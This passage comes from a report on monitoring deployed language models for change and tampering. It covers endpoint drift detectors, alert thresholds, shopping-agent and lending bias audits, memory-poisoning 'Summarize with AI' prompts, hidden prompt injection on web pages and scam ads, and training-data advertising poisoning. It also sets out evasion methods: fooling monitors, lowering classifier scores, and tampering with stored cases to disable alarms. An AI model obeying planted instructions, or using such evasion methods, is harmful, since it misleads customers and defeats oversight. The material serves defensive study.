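Border inputs are specific to a model, so the operator may have to search for new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into embeddings and measures how far these have moved. It adds up the evidence over successive rounds, which limits false alarms from repeated testing. In controlled tests, it detected a new model version, different serving software and quantization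 in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

All these monitors compare an endpoint with its own past behaviour, so that behaviour must be reasonably stable. On one provider's endpoint for the model Kimi K2, the Stability Monitor signalled a change in nearly every round. *KBF* (2026) excludes such methods from its comparison because the relay services it examines keep changing their underlying systems.

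### An alarm does not identify the cause

In December 2025, the Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, but there had been no tampering and perhaps no effect on any customer's work.

In 2025, users of the social network X three times received a version of xAI's model Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. If the same edits had reached an endpoint whose log-probabilities a customer was monitoring, the customer could have detected them, but could not have used the log-probabilities to tell the employees' edits from the faulty update.

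S also doesn't show whether the change matters for lending. A new chip could move the log-probabilities after "x" without changing any loan recommendations, while a LoRA update too small to notice could, in principle, change recommendations for one group of applicants. To check, the lender can replay its reference set and compare the answers case by case. The monitor helps the lender decide when to do this and dates the change to within a day or so.

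A vendor that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the monitor's requests and send only those to the old model. An unusual prompt such as "x", sent once an hour, is easy to recognise. Prompts that resemble real applications would be harder to single out, but they cost more.

### Watching the real traffic

Fixed prompts sent straight to the vendor's model bypass everything the lender has added. If someone swaps the policy page on self-employed applicants or plants a note in the system's memory of a customer, the model's answer to a test prompt such as "x" stays the same. The lender can check its own prompt and documents by sending stored applications through the whole system, but this doesn't test new applicants' letters or the memories stored for real customers.

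To cover these, the lender has to monitor the live decisions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a change-point problem. The operator reduces each case to a number, such as a risk score. The distribution of these numbers changes at some unknown moment, and the monitor has to raise an alarm soon afterwards, with few false alarms beforehand. The paper's list of possible sources of change includes the users' prompts, the model, the document store and the tools. Live monitoring covers all of them, so an alarm could equally mean that the applicants have changed.

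*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a simple monitor of this type on programs that rate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The monitor compares a sliding window of the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of the two samples that fall at or below the cut-off. For example, if 80% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.25.

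Consecutive windows share most of their scores, so the usual significance tables do not apply. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no shift, recorded the highest value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment had 800 runs, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream without a switch raised none. Leong calls this control-validated detection. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the switch, which would be about three hours at 10,000 applications a month. Every run eventually raised an alarm, but in the other 13.2% it came before the switch or the matching stream also raised one.

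The task was easy in some ways because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor only had to detect an abrupt change in the kind of prompt. The experiment did not test whether it could detect a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the changed share had to reach about 20% for the monitor to detect it 80% of the time, and detection took about 365 prompts. If tampering affected one broker who supplied 5% of the lender's applications, a single monitor for all applications would probably miss it. A separate monitor for each broker would have a much better chance of detecting it.

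Harmless variety in the prompts also raised the false alarm rate. It rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong applied a threshold set on uniform traffic to prompts from several sources, including computer code and creative writing. A new threshold based on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The shop would face the same problem in December, when customers start asking for gifts, unless its reference sample included traffic from the previous December.

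An attacker can also avoid this monitor by making bad cases score as normal, because the monitor checks only scores. Leong used 22 harmful prompts with added text that lowered their scores on one of the programs. The monitor of that program's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, but the runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they do not give a reliable miss rate.

### Alert thresholds after a model update

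A model update can make alert thresholds unreliable. Suppose the lender sends an application to its fraud team when its score exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of honest applications exceed it. If the vendor's update raises every score slightly, far more honest applications may exceed the threshold, even if the model ranks applications as well as before.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect with probes that flag harmful prompts. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers inside an LLM as it processes a prompt. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the LLM with its successor without changing the probe or threshold.

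In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC, the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, fell by only 0.0058, so an operator who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. At the same rates, 10,000 honest applications to the lender would trigger about 1,500 alerts instead of 100, which the fraud team could easily mistake for an attack.

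Thresholds did not always fail. Shire and Kim made 18 comparisons in two phases. The first nine mostly replaced a raw model with a version trained to follow instructions, and the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine mainly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, which is closer to what a vendor's customers experience. In this second group, the rate at least doubled in two cases, stayed within a factor of two in six, and fell by more than half in one. The fall is more dangerous than the increases, because detection of harmful prompts also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%, and the reduction in false alarms could have been mistaken for an improvement. The phases also used different data and input formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference between them.

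A lender that rents its model cannot attach a probe, but any fixed cut-off it applies to the vendor's scores probably has the same problem. The lender can check a cut-off by keeping a set of harmless cases, running them through the new model and counting how many exceed the old threshold. In the first phase, this count identified 93.6% of the damaged thresholds and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores identified 96.6% of the damaged thresholds but cleared only 54.3% of the others, because it reacts to any change in the scores, even far from the threshold.

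If the threshold has failed, the operator can set a new one from the stored cases. Shire and Kim found that this brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine first-phase comparisons, but an attacker can exploit it. With 1,000 stored cases and a 1% target, roughly the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When the researchers replaced ten of the harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose above the scores of every harmless prompt, and the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An insider who can edit the stored cases could therefore tamper with them and let the next routine update disable the alarm. To detect such edits, the lender should keep a checksum of the cases where the people who maintain them cannot change it.

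## A shopping agent's preferences before and after a model update

An update can change which products a system favours as well as how well it works. A shopping agent is an LLM that looks through a shop's listings and picks a product for a customer. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of several of these agents. While they were writing, Google replaced one of the models they had tested. When they repeated part of the experiment, the new version often bought different products from the same catalogue, although the update was an ordinary release and involved no attacker.

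### The mock shop

The researchers built an online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. It covers eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, with listings taken from Amazon. The agent receives a screenshot and a general request to find something good for a typical person, then puts one item in the basket.

In a real shop, good products often appear near the top of the page, so sales figures can't show whether an agent chose a product for its quality or its position. To separate the two, the software generated 500 randomized versions of the page for each category. In each one, it shuffled the products, changed most prices by up to about a third, and altered the ratings and numbers of reviews. It also gave a "Sponsored" label to between one and four products, an "Overall Pick" label to one other product, and a low-stock notice to one more. Because the software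 assigned the labels at random, a product's quality can't explain why agents choose it more often when it has one.

To estimate each effect, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices. It gives every product j on the page a score:

Uⱼ = β₁(top row) + β₂(column) + β₃(labels) + β₄ ln(price) + β₅(rating) + β₆ ln(reviews) + θⱼ

The last term, θⱼ, is the agent's preference for the product itself, including its brand and description. Softmax turns the eight scores into choice probabilities. Fitting finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

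For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of "Overall Pick" was 1.06, so the label multiplies the odds that the agent chooses a product by exp(1.06), or about 2.89. A product that the agent chooses 10% of the time has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The label raises its odds to 0.321, a probability of 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
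|---|---|---|---|
| Gains "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Position still affected the agents' choices when they received a plain text list instead of a screenshot.

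### What the update changed

Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview. To compare them, the researchers kept the listings fixed and shuffled only their positions. The coefficient for the top row rose from −0.071 in the older model to +0.586 in the newer one. If all eight products were identical, the older model would choose a product in the top row 48% of the time, and the newer one 64% of the time.

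Individual products' shares of choices changed more. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1% and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6%. Allouah and colleagues print these figures with a percent sign but probably mean percentage points, because the figures describe changes in share and the paper elsewhere gives one gain as both 21.8% and 21.8 percentage points. If so, a product with 40% of choices would fall to about 15%, whereas a relative loss would leave it with about 30%. The most popular product also changed in some categories, for example from Cottonelle to Angel Soft in toilet paper.

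A model's preferences can also change while its name stays the same. The researchers ran the full experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659, a difference of more than five standard errors, which the researchers did not explain. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift. A shop therefore needs to record the date of each measurement and repeat its measurements over time.

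The shop's own staff could produce a similar jump by changing the prompt. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore position and added that the customer was price sensitive, the top-row coefficient went from +0.659 to −0.206. Sellers can also cause a jump by editing a listing. In another test, GPT-4.1 chose a mousepad 21.8 percentage points more often after an LLM rewrote its title using only the product's real features, though three-quarters of such rewrites made no significant difference.

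### Measuring a preference well enough to notice a new one

A shop that wants to know whether its assistant has begun to favour one brand of kettle should first remove the effect of the order in which the assistant sees the options, which can be very large. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models tested tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies an advantage 10 to 30 times that of better quality. If a change to the shop's search software merely makes the favoured kettle appear first more often, the assistant's sales will look like a new brand bias.

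Shuffling fixes this, but it can hide the order effect. An agent that always takes the first of two kettles will choose each brand half the time in a balanced test, just like an agent with no preference. The shop should therefore record the position of each choice as well as the brand.

The products in the test should also be close in quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, point out that a capable model picks a clearly better option whatever its biases, so an easy test conceals them. But if the options are equally good, random choices are hard to distinguish from bias. Their shopping test includes one product that meets every requirement in a request and others that each miss exactly one. They then add a marketing claim or a false brand to one of the weaker products and measure how often the agent's choice stays the same, which they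 call the robustness rate. A shop could calculate this rate for each model version, and a fall would show that such claims had become more effective.

The more test requests the shop runs, the smaller the change it can detect. If the assistant chose a certain kettle in 20% of 1,000 test requests before an update and in 26% of 1,000 afterwards, the rise would be about three standard errors. With 100 requests per version, the same rise would be only about one standard error, and the shop could not tell it from chance. Both versions should receive the same requests, with the same products in the same shuffled orders and under the same system prompt.

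### Stating a cue's influence as a price

How often an agent chooses a product is a poor measure of a strong preference, because the share can't rise above 100%. If the agent already chose one kettle every time at equal prices, someone could make the bias much stronger without changing that share. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this limit by measuring how much extra the agent will let the customer pay for the product it prefers.

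Price-equivalent auditing compares two products with the same price, rating and specifications, one of which has a cue, such as the sentence "Only a few left in stock." The auditor raises that product's price in steps, from 0% to 26% above the other's, and records how often the agent still chooses it. The price-equivalent is the lowest premium at which the agent chooses the product in only half of the trials. If the agent chose it in 55% of trials at a premium of 12% and in 40% at 18%, a straight line between the two points would give a price-equivalent of 14%.

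The auditors ran 24 trials for each pair of products at each price. The product with the cue appeared first in half of these trials, and each product in the pair carried the cue equally often. The audit used six pairs per category and took 113,472 trials across seven models. The main model was GPT-4o, which is now well behind the newest systems, so the numbers below illustrate the method better than they describe current agents.

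In all 144 trials at equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. It still chose that product most of the time until the premium reached 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. This premium is the description's price-equivalent. Six of the conditions tested won at least 95% of the equal-price trials, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A condition that won more equal-price trials could also have a lower price-equivalent. The low-stock sentence won 95% of these trials but was worth only 1.6%, while telling the agent that nine in ten buyers keep a product, when the rival's listing stated that one in ten returns it, won 72% and was worth 22.3%.

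A high price-equivalent can also mean that a model is not very sensitive to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price. But when two products without cues differed only in price, it chose the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials. The auditor needs to run this control on every version, since an update that made the model less sensitive to price would raise every cue's price-equivalent.

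Buecheler and colleagues found that rewording the request moved the values of strong cues by up to about eight points, so the shop should not treat a two-point change as meaningful. The experimental set-up matters even more. When agents chose between two matched cards in that study, being listed first was worth a price increase of no more than 3.2% for the models that responded strongly to price. Allouah and colleagues had agents choose among eight different products on a mock shop page, and calculated from the coefficients that moving to the top row was worth a 113% higher price with Claude Sonnet 4, though that figure extrapolates well beyond most of the price changes in their experiment. The shop can therefore compare a new measurement only with an old one made in the same way.

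### How much brand preference is normal

Models learn about famous brands from their training text, so some preference for them is expected. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating, reviews and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Smaller tests with Anker cables and Duracell batteries produced the same result.

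A small advantage for the rival was enough to offset this preference. On average, an invented brand won half of the direct comparisons if its rating was 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. The known brand could therefore charge about 8% more and still win half. When quality, order and brand all varied, brand explained 1.2% of the variation in ranking, position in the list explained 6.5%, and rating, price and reviews together explained 82.4%.

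The averages don't show how much the models differed. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. If a shop switched between these models, its known brands would gain or lose sales, even if both vendors were honest.

Competitors' wording can change brand shares just as much. When one invented brand added authoritative claims, such as a fabricated clinical trial, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. The real brand's share recovered to 93.8% when all nine invented brands added such claims. The shop should therefore keep a copy of the listings with each baseline and use that copy to test new versions.

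It would therefore be unremarkable if the kettle beat an unknown rival with identical specifications every time. It would be more informative if the rival needed a 7% discount to win half the time before the update and a 20% discount after it.

### Paired tests in lending

In lending, the corresponding test uses two applications that differ in only one attribute. Lenders most often use it to check for discrimination on legally protected attributes such as race or sex. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. In the paper's August 2025 version, the main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and recommended interest rates that were 0.35 percentage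 points higher on average. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points.

The pattern was similar across eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and it also appeared when race was signalled by names or cities rather than stated. The paper equates the 8.5-point approval gap with a 52-point difference in credit score, but *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, a set of conference slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues, equates the same gap with 120 points. The approval gap is therefore a safer baseline than its credit-score equivalent.

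When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the racial gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. If someone deleted such an instruction from a lender's prompt, a racial gap could suddenly appear with no change to the model.

Newer evidence is more reassuring, though not directly comparable. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. Only the applicants' names signalled race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In rankings, being listed first had about twice the effect of the largest demographic difference, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that order mattered more.

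A finding of no bias means little unless the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted biases of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, and one of 0.10 places as 0.08, but the smaller estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The lender can do the same by altering a known share of the stored answers for one group and checking whether its test detects the change.

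The two audits also reveal some pitfalls in testing. Models gave tied ranks to every set of identical applications shown side by side, and usually recognised such a set as a fairness test, so the lender should send the two applications in separate requests. In another part of the study, the two groups had received different applications, which made rewording the instructions seem to reverse the racial gap, with a difference of −0.32 points. The effect fell to −0.01 when the comparison used the same applications. A medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), traced its one apparent pattern to a single name, and recommends using several names per group and auditing each deployed configuration separately.

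### Counting pairs before and after an update

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) shows how to count the results. A model assessed 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, and in each pair one applicant had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. It approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs. The model approved only the white applicant in 12 of these and only the Black applicant in the other 10. By the reasoning Kübler and colleagues apply to changed test answers, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 83% of the time.

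Suppose the lender had this baseline and then ran the same pairs through an updated model. This time, 40 decisions favoured only the white applicant and 12 favoured only the Black applicant. That split would be very unlikely by chance, but to find out whether the gap has grown, the lender has to compare the two versions. The net difference was 12 − 10 = 2 before the update and 40 − 12 = 28 after it, an increase of 26. If chance affects each version independently, the standard error of this increase is about √(22 + 52), or 8.6, so the gap has grown by about three standard errors. The overall approval gap would still be under two percentage points.

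For interest rates, the lender should record both the average gap and how many pairs received different rates, because opposite gaps can cancel out in the average. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports both. Three of the open models it tested had average racial gaps at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points that an earlier study found in real lending.

A test that changes only one attribute can miss discrimination through others. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that postcode and type of employment are correlated with protected attributes, so an application with only the race field changed may not resemble any real applicant. The paper instead matches real people from different groups who have similar finances. A lender checking for tampering also needs pairs that differ only in postcode, and others that differ only in the broker, because a rule that penalised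 one postcode would not show up in pairs that differ only in race.

### Which biases call for an inquiry

Models commonly favour known brands or options listed early without any interference, and several have treated applicants differently by race, so a bias that the lender or shop finds in its first measurement is not a sign of tampering. The bias may still be illegal or cost the firm money, so it needs correcting. Someone could have caused it deliberately by planting advertising in the training data, but finding it at launch does not show whether it was planted or learned from ordinary text.

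A bias that appears between two measurements must have a cause in that interval, and the operator can look for it. The Gemini case shows why the operator should investigate before accusing anyone. The operator can test the old and new models, each with both the old and new prompts. If the bias appears only with the new model, the vendor's update is the likely source. If it appears only with the new prompt, the operator should check the change records. The same comparison works for the catalogue and the policy documents. Testing with the customer's stored memory switched off would show whether the bias comes from that memory, where a company could have planted an instruction.

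The old model may no longer be available when a shop wants to compare it with the new one. Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview when it released the successor, so a shop that had not already saved the old model's answers could not have made the comparison.

The shop can also refit the choice model to see which coefficients moved. If the new version gives more weight to ratings, highly rated products from many sellers should be chosen more often. A rise in θ for a single brand, with everything else stable, would be more suspicious, although the swings for individual products in the Gemini update suggest that updates without tampering can cause this too. The shop should not adopt the new results as its baseline until it has found the cause, because it would then be judging later versions against a baseline that includes any tampering.

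## Companies that plant instructions in an assistant's memory

A sudden preference for one brand can also come from an assistant's memory, in which case only some customers see it. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to create such preferences. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A visitor who clicked could end up with a lasting note in her assistant's memory that she had never read. This counts as tampering, even though nobody broke into anything, because she authorised only the summary.

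### Fifty prompts in sixty days

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant instructions in an assistant's memory (the summary of their report gives "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. A financial blog used a prompt meant to make assistants rely on it for questions about cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made website tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often by AI systems.

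These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether a stored note changed any later answer. Its example of the storage step uses a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract after a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported behaviours no longer worked on Microsoft's own Copilot. The true number of prompts is probably higher than 50, because the search could miss buttons that people clicked on websites rather than in emails.

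Researchers have tested such attacks in the laboratory. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used outside content to get assistants to store false memories, and succeeded in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, studied what happens after storage by planting instructions in the files that two coding agents use as memory. One of the three goals they tested was to steer the agent on brands. The instructions could influence the current session and later ones, but the success rate varied substantially with the model, the attacker's goal and the sequence of attacks.

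Gadgil and colleagues wrote the instructions into the files directly and found that outside content rarely made the agents overwrite these files. The two studies tested different kinds of memory, which may explain why this result differs from the 99.8%. Coding agents keep the user's standing instructions in these files and appear to protect them more than a chat assistant protects its saved facts. An operator therefore can't assume that a result from one product applies to another.

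### A preference that only some customers see

Suppose the shop's assistant keeps a memory for each customer, and a kettle maker has planted a note in 0.5% of these memories. When an affected customer asks for a kettle, the assistant recommends that maker's product 80% of the time, compared with 20% for everyone else. The brand's overall share is then

0.995 × 20% + 0.005 × 80% = 20.3%.

With 10,000 kettle requests a month, the difference between two months' rates has a standard error of nearly 0.6 percentage points, so nobody would notice a rise of 0.3 points. Breaking the results down by region or product type may not help either, because the affected customers might have nothing in common except a click. Measuring each customer separately would isolate the effect, but few people request kettles often enough to establish a rate.

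The timing is also misleading. A customer might click the button in March and first ask about kettles in June, when the shop's change records show nothing relevant. Customers click on different dates, so the bias has no common starting point, unlike one caused by a vendor's update. It can also come and go, because a note affects an answer only if the software retrieves it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that planted content came back in over 80% of later tasks for two of them, but only 33% for another.

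Testing the model with fixed prompts sent straight to the vendor would not detect the planted instructions, because they are stored in the assistant's memory and the model's weights have not changed. The shuffled-product tests that measure brand preference would also give normal results if the shop ran them from a new account with an empty memory. If the shop asked the vendor, the vendor could truthfully say that the model had not changed.

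### Comparing answers with memory on and off

To detect the planted note, the shop has to test the assistant with the affected customer's memory and then without it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to study whether assistants become less safe as they accumulate memories. The first experiment ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee of the energy company Enron, in the period before its collapse. Unsafe answers, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time, but they also did so when the assistant had no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Without the comparison, a reader could have wrongly attributed the whole rise to memory.

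The researchers therefore froze the memory at several points and sent the same test requests to the model with each frozen copy and to the same model with no memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content could have come from a stored entry. The assistants with memory still gave more unsafe answers, and the rate generally rose as the memory grew.

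The shop can use the same approach:

1. Copy the customer's memory and test the copy in read-only mode, so that the test requests do not create new entries.
2. Send a request for a kettle 20 times with the memory and 20 times without it. Keep everything else the same, including the order of the products.
3. Compare how often the assistant recommends the suspect brand.

If the assistant recommended the brand 16 times with the memory and 5 times without it, the difference would be about three and a half standard errors. One run with the memory and one without would not be enough because, as *ConMem* (2026) points out, answers also vary for reasons unrelated to memory. If the memory had no effect and the assistant recommended the brand a quarter of the time, the brand would still appear only in the answer with the memory in about 19% (0.25 × 0.75) of such pairs.

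Differing answers are easy to count when each answer is one product, but for longer advice the shop needs a rule for deciding whether two answers differ. The test in *Know It, Act on It* (2026) is whether the answer given with memory reflects a stored preference in a way that the answer given without it does not. The paper also warns against favouring an answer because it is longer.

If turning memory off changes the answer, memory influenced it, but memory is supposed to influence answers. The customer may have told the assistant that she likes this brand, or the assistant may have made a mistake on its own. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant read two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a colleague £25,000. It stored a summary giving the range for European staff, then told a third employee that she would receive £20,000.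 No attacker was involved, but a test with memory off would have flagged this answer too. To distinguish tampering from a real preference or a bad summary, the shop has to find the memory entry responsible and trace its source. This is much easier if the software records the date, session and source of every entry.

If the memory is short, someone can read it. Otherwise the shop can remove one entry at a time and see when the preference disappears. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this takes a separate replay for each entry. With 40 entries and 20 runs each, the shop would need 800 runs for one customer. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks entries by suspicion, based on the effect of removing each one and how poorly it fits with the rest. In its two test settings, deleting the suspicious entries substantially reduced the attacks' success.

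Removing entries one at a time can fail if the planted note has spread. Software can copy planted content into new or rewritten entries, and *MemoryDojo* found signs of this in all five memory systems. If two entries favour the kettle maker, removing either one leaves the preference in place, so each looks harmless on its own. Removing entries in groups avoids this. After any deletion, the shop should repeat the comparison to check that the two sets of answers now agree.

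### Searching links and reading memories

Microsoft advises security teams to search for the links that plant these instructions. The links lead to an AI assistant and contain a prefilled request with words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". Microsoft provides searches that look for them in emails, Microsoft Teams messages and records of clicked links. It suggests similar searches of browser histories and web proxy logs, which record the sites staff visit. A match shows that someone may have clicked such a link, so the next step is to check what the assistant has stored in its memory for that person.

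The sample searches cover one week, and users can extend them to 30 days. In the kettle example, the customer clicked three months before the symptom appeared, so a search started when the symptom appeared would miss the click. The operator would have to run the search regularly or keep the records longer.

Keyword searches also produce many false alarms. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched web pages for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed only 43% as injections, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. Microsoft's list includes everyday words such as "cite", so it would match an innocent button that asks for a summary with citations. A company could also avoid the search by rewording its request.

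Microsoft recommends that individual users check where a link leads before clicking, read the assistant's saved memories, delete unfamiliar entries and clear the memory periodically. But most entries are unfamiliar. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of them without an explicit instruction from the user. An instruction about how to treat a named company is a better warning sign than an entry the user does not remember. CJR also reports that deleted memories have sometimes resurfaced, which is another reason to test again after a deletion.

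Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal a planted note, but a sensible explanation does not rule one out. An assistant that favours a kettle because of a note can still list the kettle's real merits.

Who can run these checks depends on where the memory is stored. A shop that stores its assistant's memories of customers can search them all for brand names without waiting for a complaint. A lender can check the assistants it provides to its staff, in case one of them clicked a summary button on a broker's website. But if a customer sends her own assistant to buy a kettle, the shop sees only the order. The memory is in her account with another company, so she would have to check it herself.

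### An advertisement written for an AI reviewer

A company can also aim instructions at a system that reads its web page only once. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to make AI systems that review advertisements approve one they should have rejected as a scam. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it is the first known case of its kind.

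Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in a heading, but saw only the attempt. It knows of no confirmed case of such text getting an advertisement past a reviewer in practice. The page also does not show whether any advertising platform's AI ever examined it.

A marketplace that uses an AI reviewer could look for successful attempts with a test similar to switching off memory. It would run the reviewer several times on the full page and several times on only the text shoppers can see. If the reviewer approved the full page but rejected the visible text, the hidden text would be the likely cause. This test would miss instructions in plain view, and it could give wrong results when hidden text has an honest purpose, such as describing pictures for blind visitors.

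The symptom differs from that of a planted memory. The reviewer would make a wrong decision about one seller's pages but treat all other sellers normally, so examining the decisions about that seller separately could reveal the problem. The effect would end once the page was gone, whereas a note in memory can influence decisions long after its source page is gone.

### How common such text is, and how often models obey it

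Khodayari and colleagues looked for prompt injection in about half of a large public crawl of the web from October 2025. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. Those pages were on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

The researchers added cases from two other sources, bringing the total to 15,387 injections. Only 1,040 of these promoted content or products, and they came from 35 hosts. Far more tried to disrupt AI systems, often by demanding nonsense output, or to stop them from reusing a site's content. Injection rates were higher on shopping sites than on most others, even among some popular ones, and comparatively low on banking sites. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors.

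The researchers then tested whether models would follow the injected instructions. They chose 100 injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. In most of the 5,200 runs, the models did not follow the injected instruction. Small models that received the page as plain text followed it most often, in 8.0% of runs. The other groups of models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the instructions in this format. Converting a page to plain text removes the layout that shows which passages were hidden, so the model receives them as ordinary content. An operator whose software converts pages this way could lower its risk by removing invisible text first.

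Rates were lower when models received the page's code or raw data, partly because long pages exceeded what some models could process, so they produced no usable answer. In six runs, a model produced a warning about the injected instruction but followed it anyway.

The prevalence figure is a lower bound, because the search covered only known phrases, mostly in English, and could not find pages that show different text to AI systems than to other visitors. The number may have grown since the search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google repeated a similar scan and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which published its own findings that week, found evidence of sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

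None of these figures measures how often the summary buttons work. Nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found told the model to abandon its task, which a capable model can recognise as suspicious. The prompts that Microsoft found mostly added a polite request to a normal one, and they reached the assistant as the user's own message. Models are built to follow their users' requests, so the buttons may well succeed more than 8% of the time on assistants that accept such requests. Testing this would require clicking the buttons from test accounts, checking which notes the assistants stored, and comparing later recommendations with memory on and off.

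## Advertising planted in training data

A planted note in an assistant's memory affects one customer, and deleting the note usually ends the effect. Advertising that a model learns in training is stored in its weights, so it can reach every customer and can also pass into other models. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added a few promotions of an invented company, Gibble, to one model's fine-tuning data, then trained a smaller model on that model's answers. The smaller model promoted Gibble more often than the larger one did.

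### Training a small model on a larger one's answers

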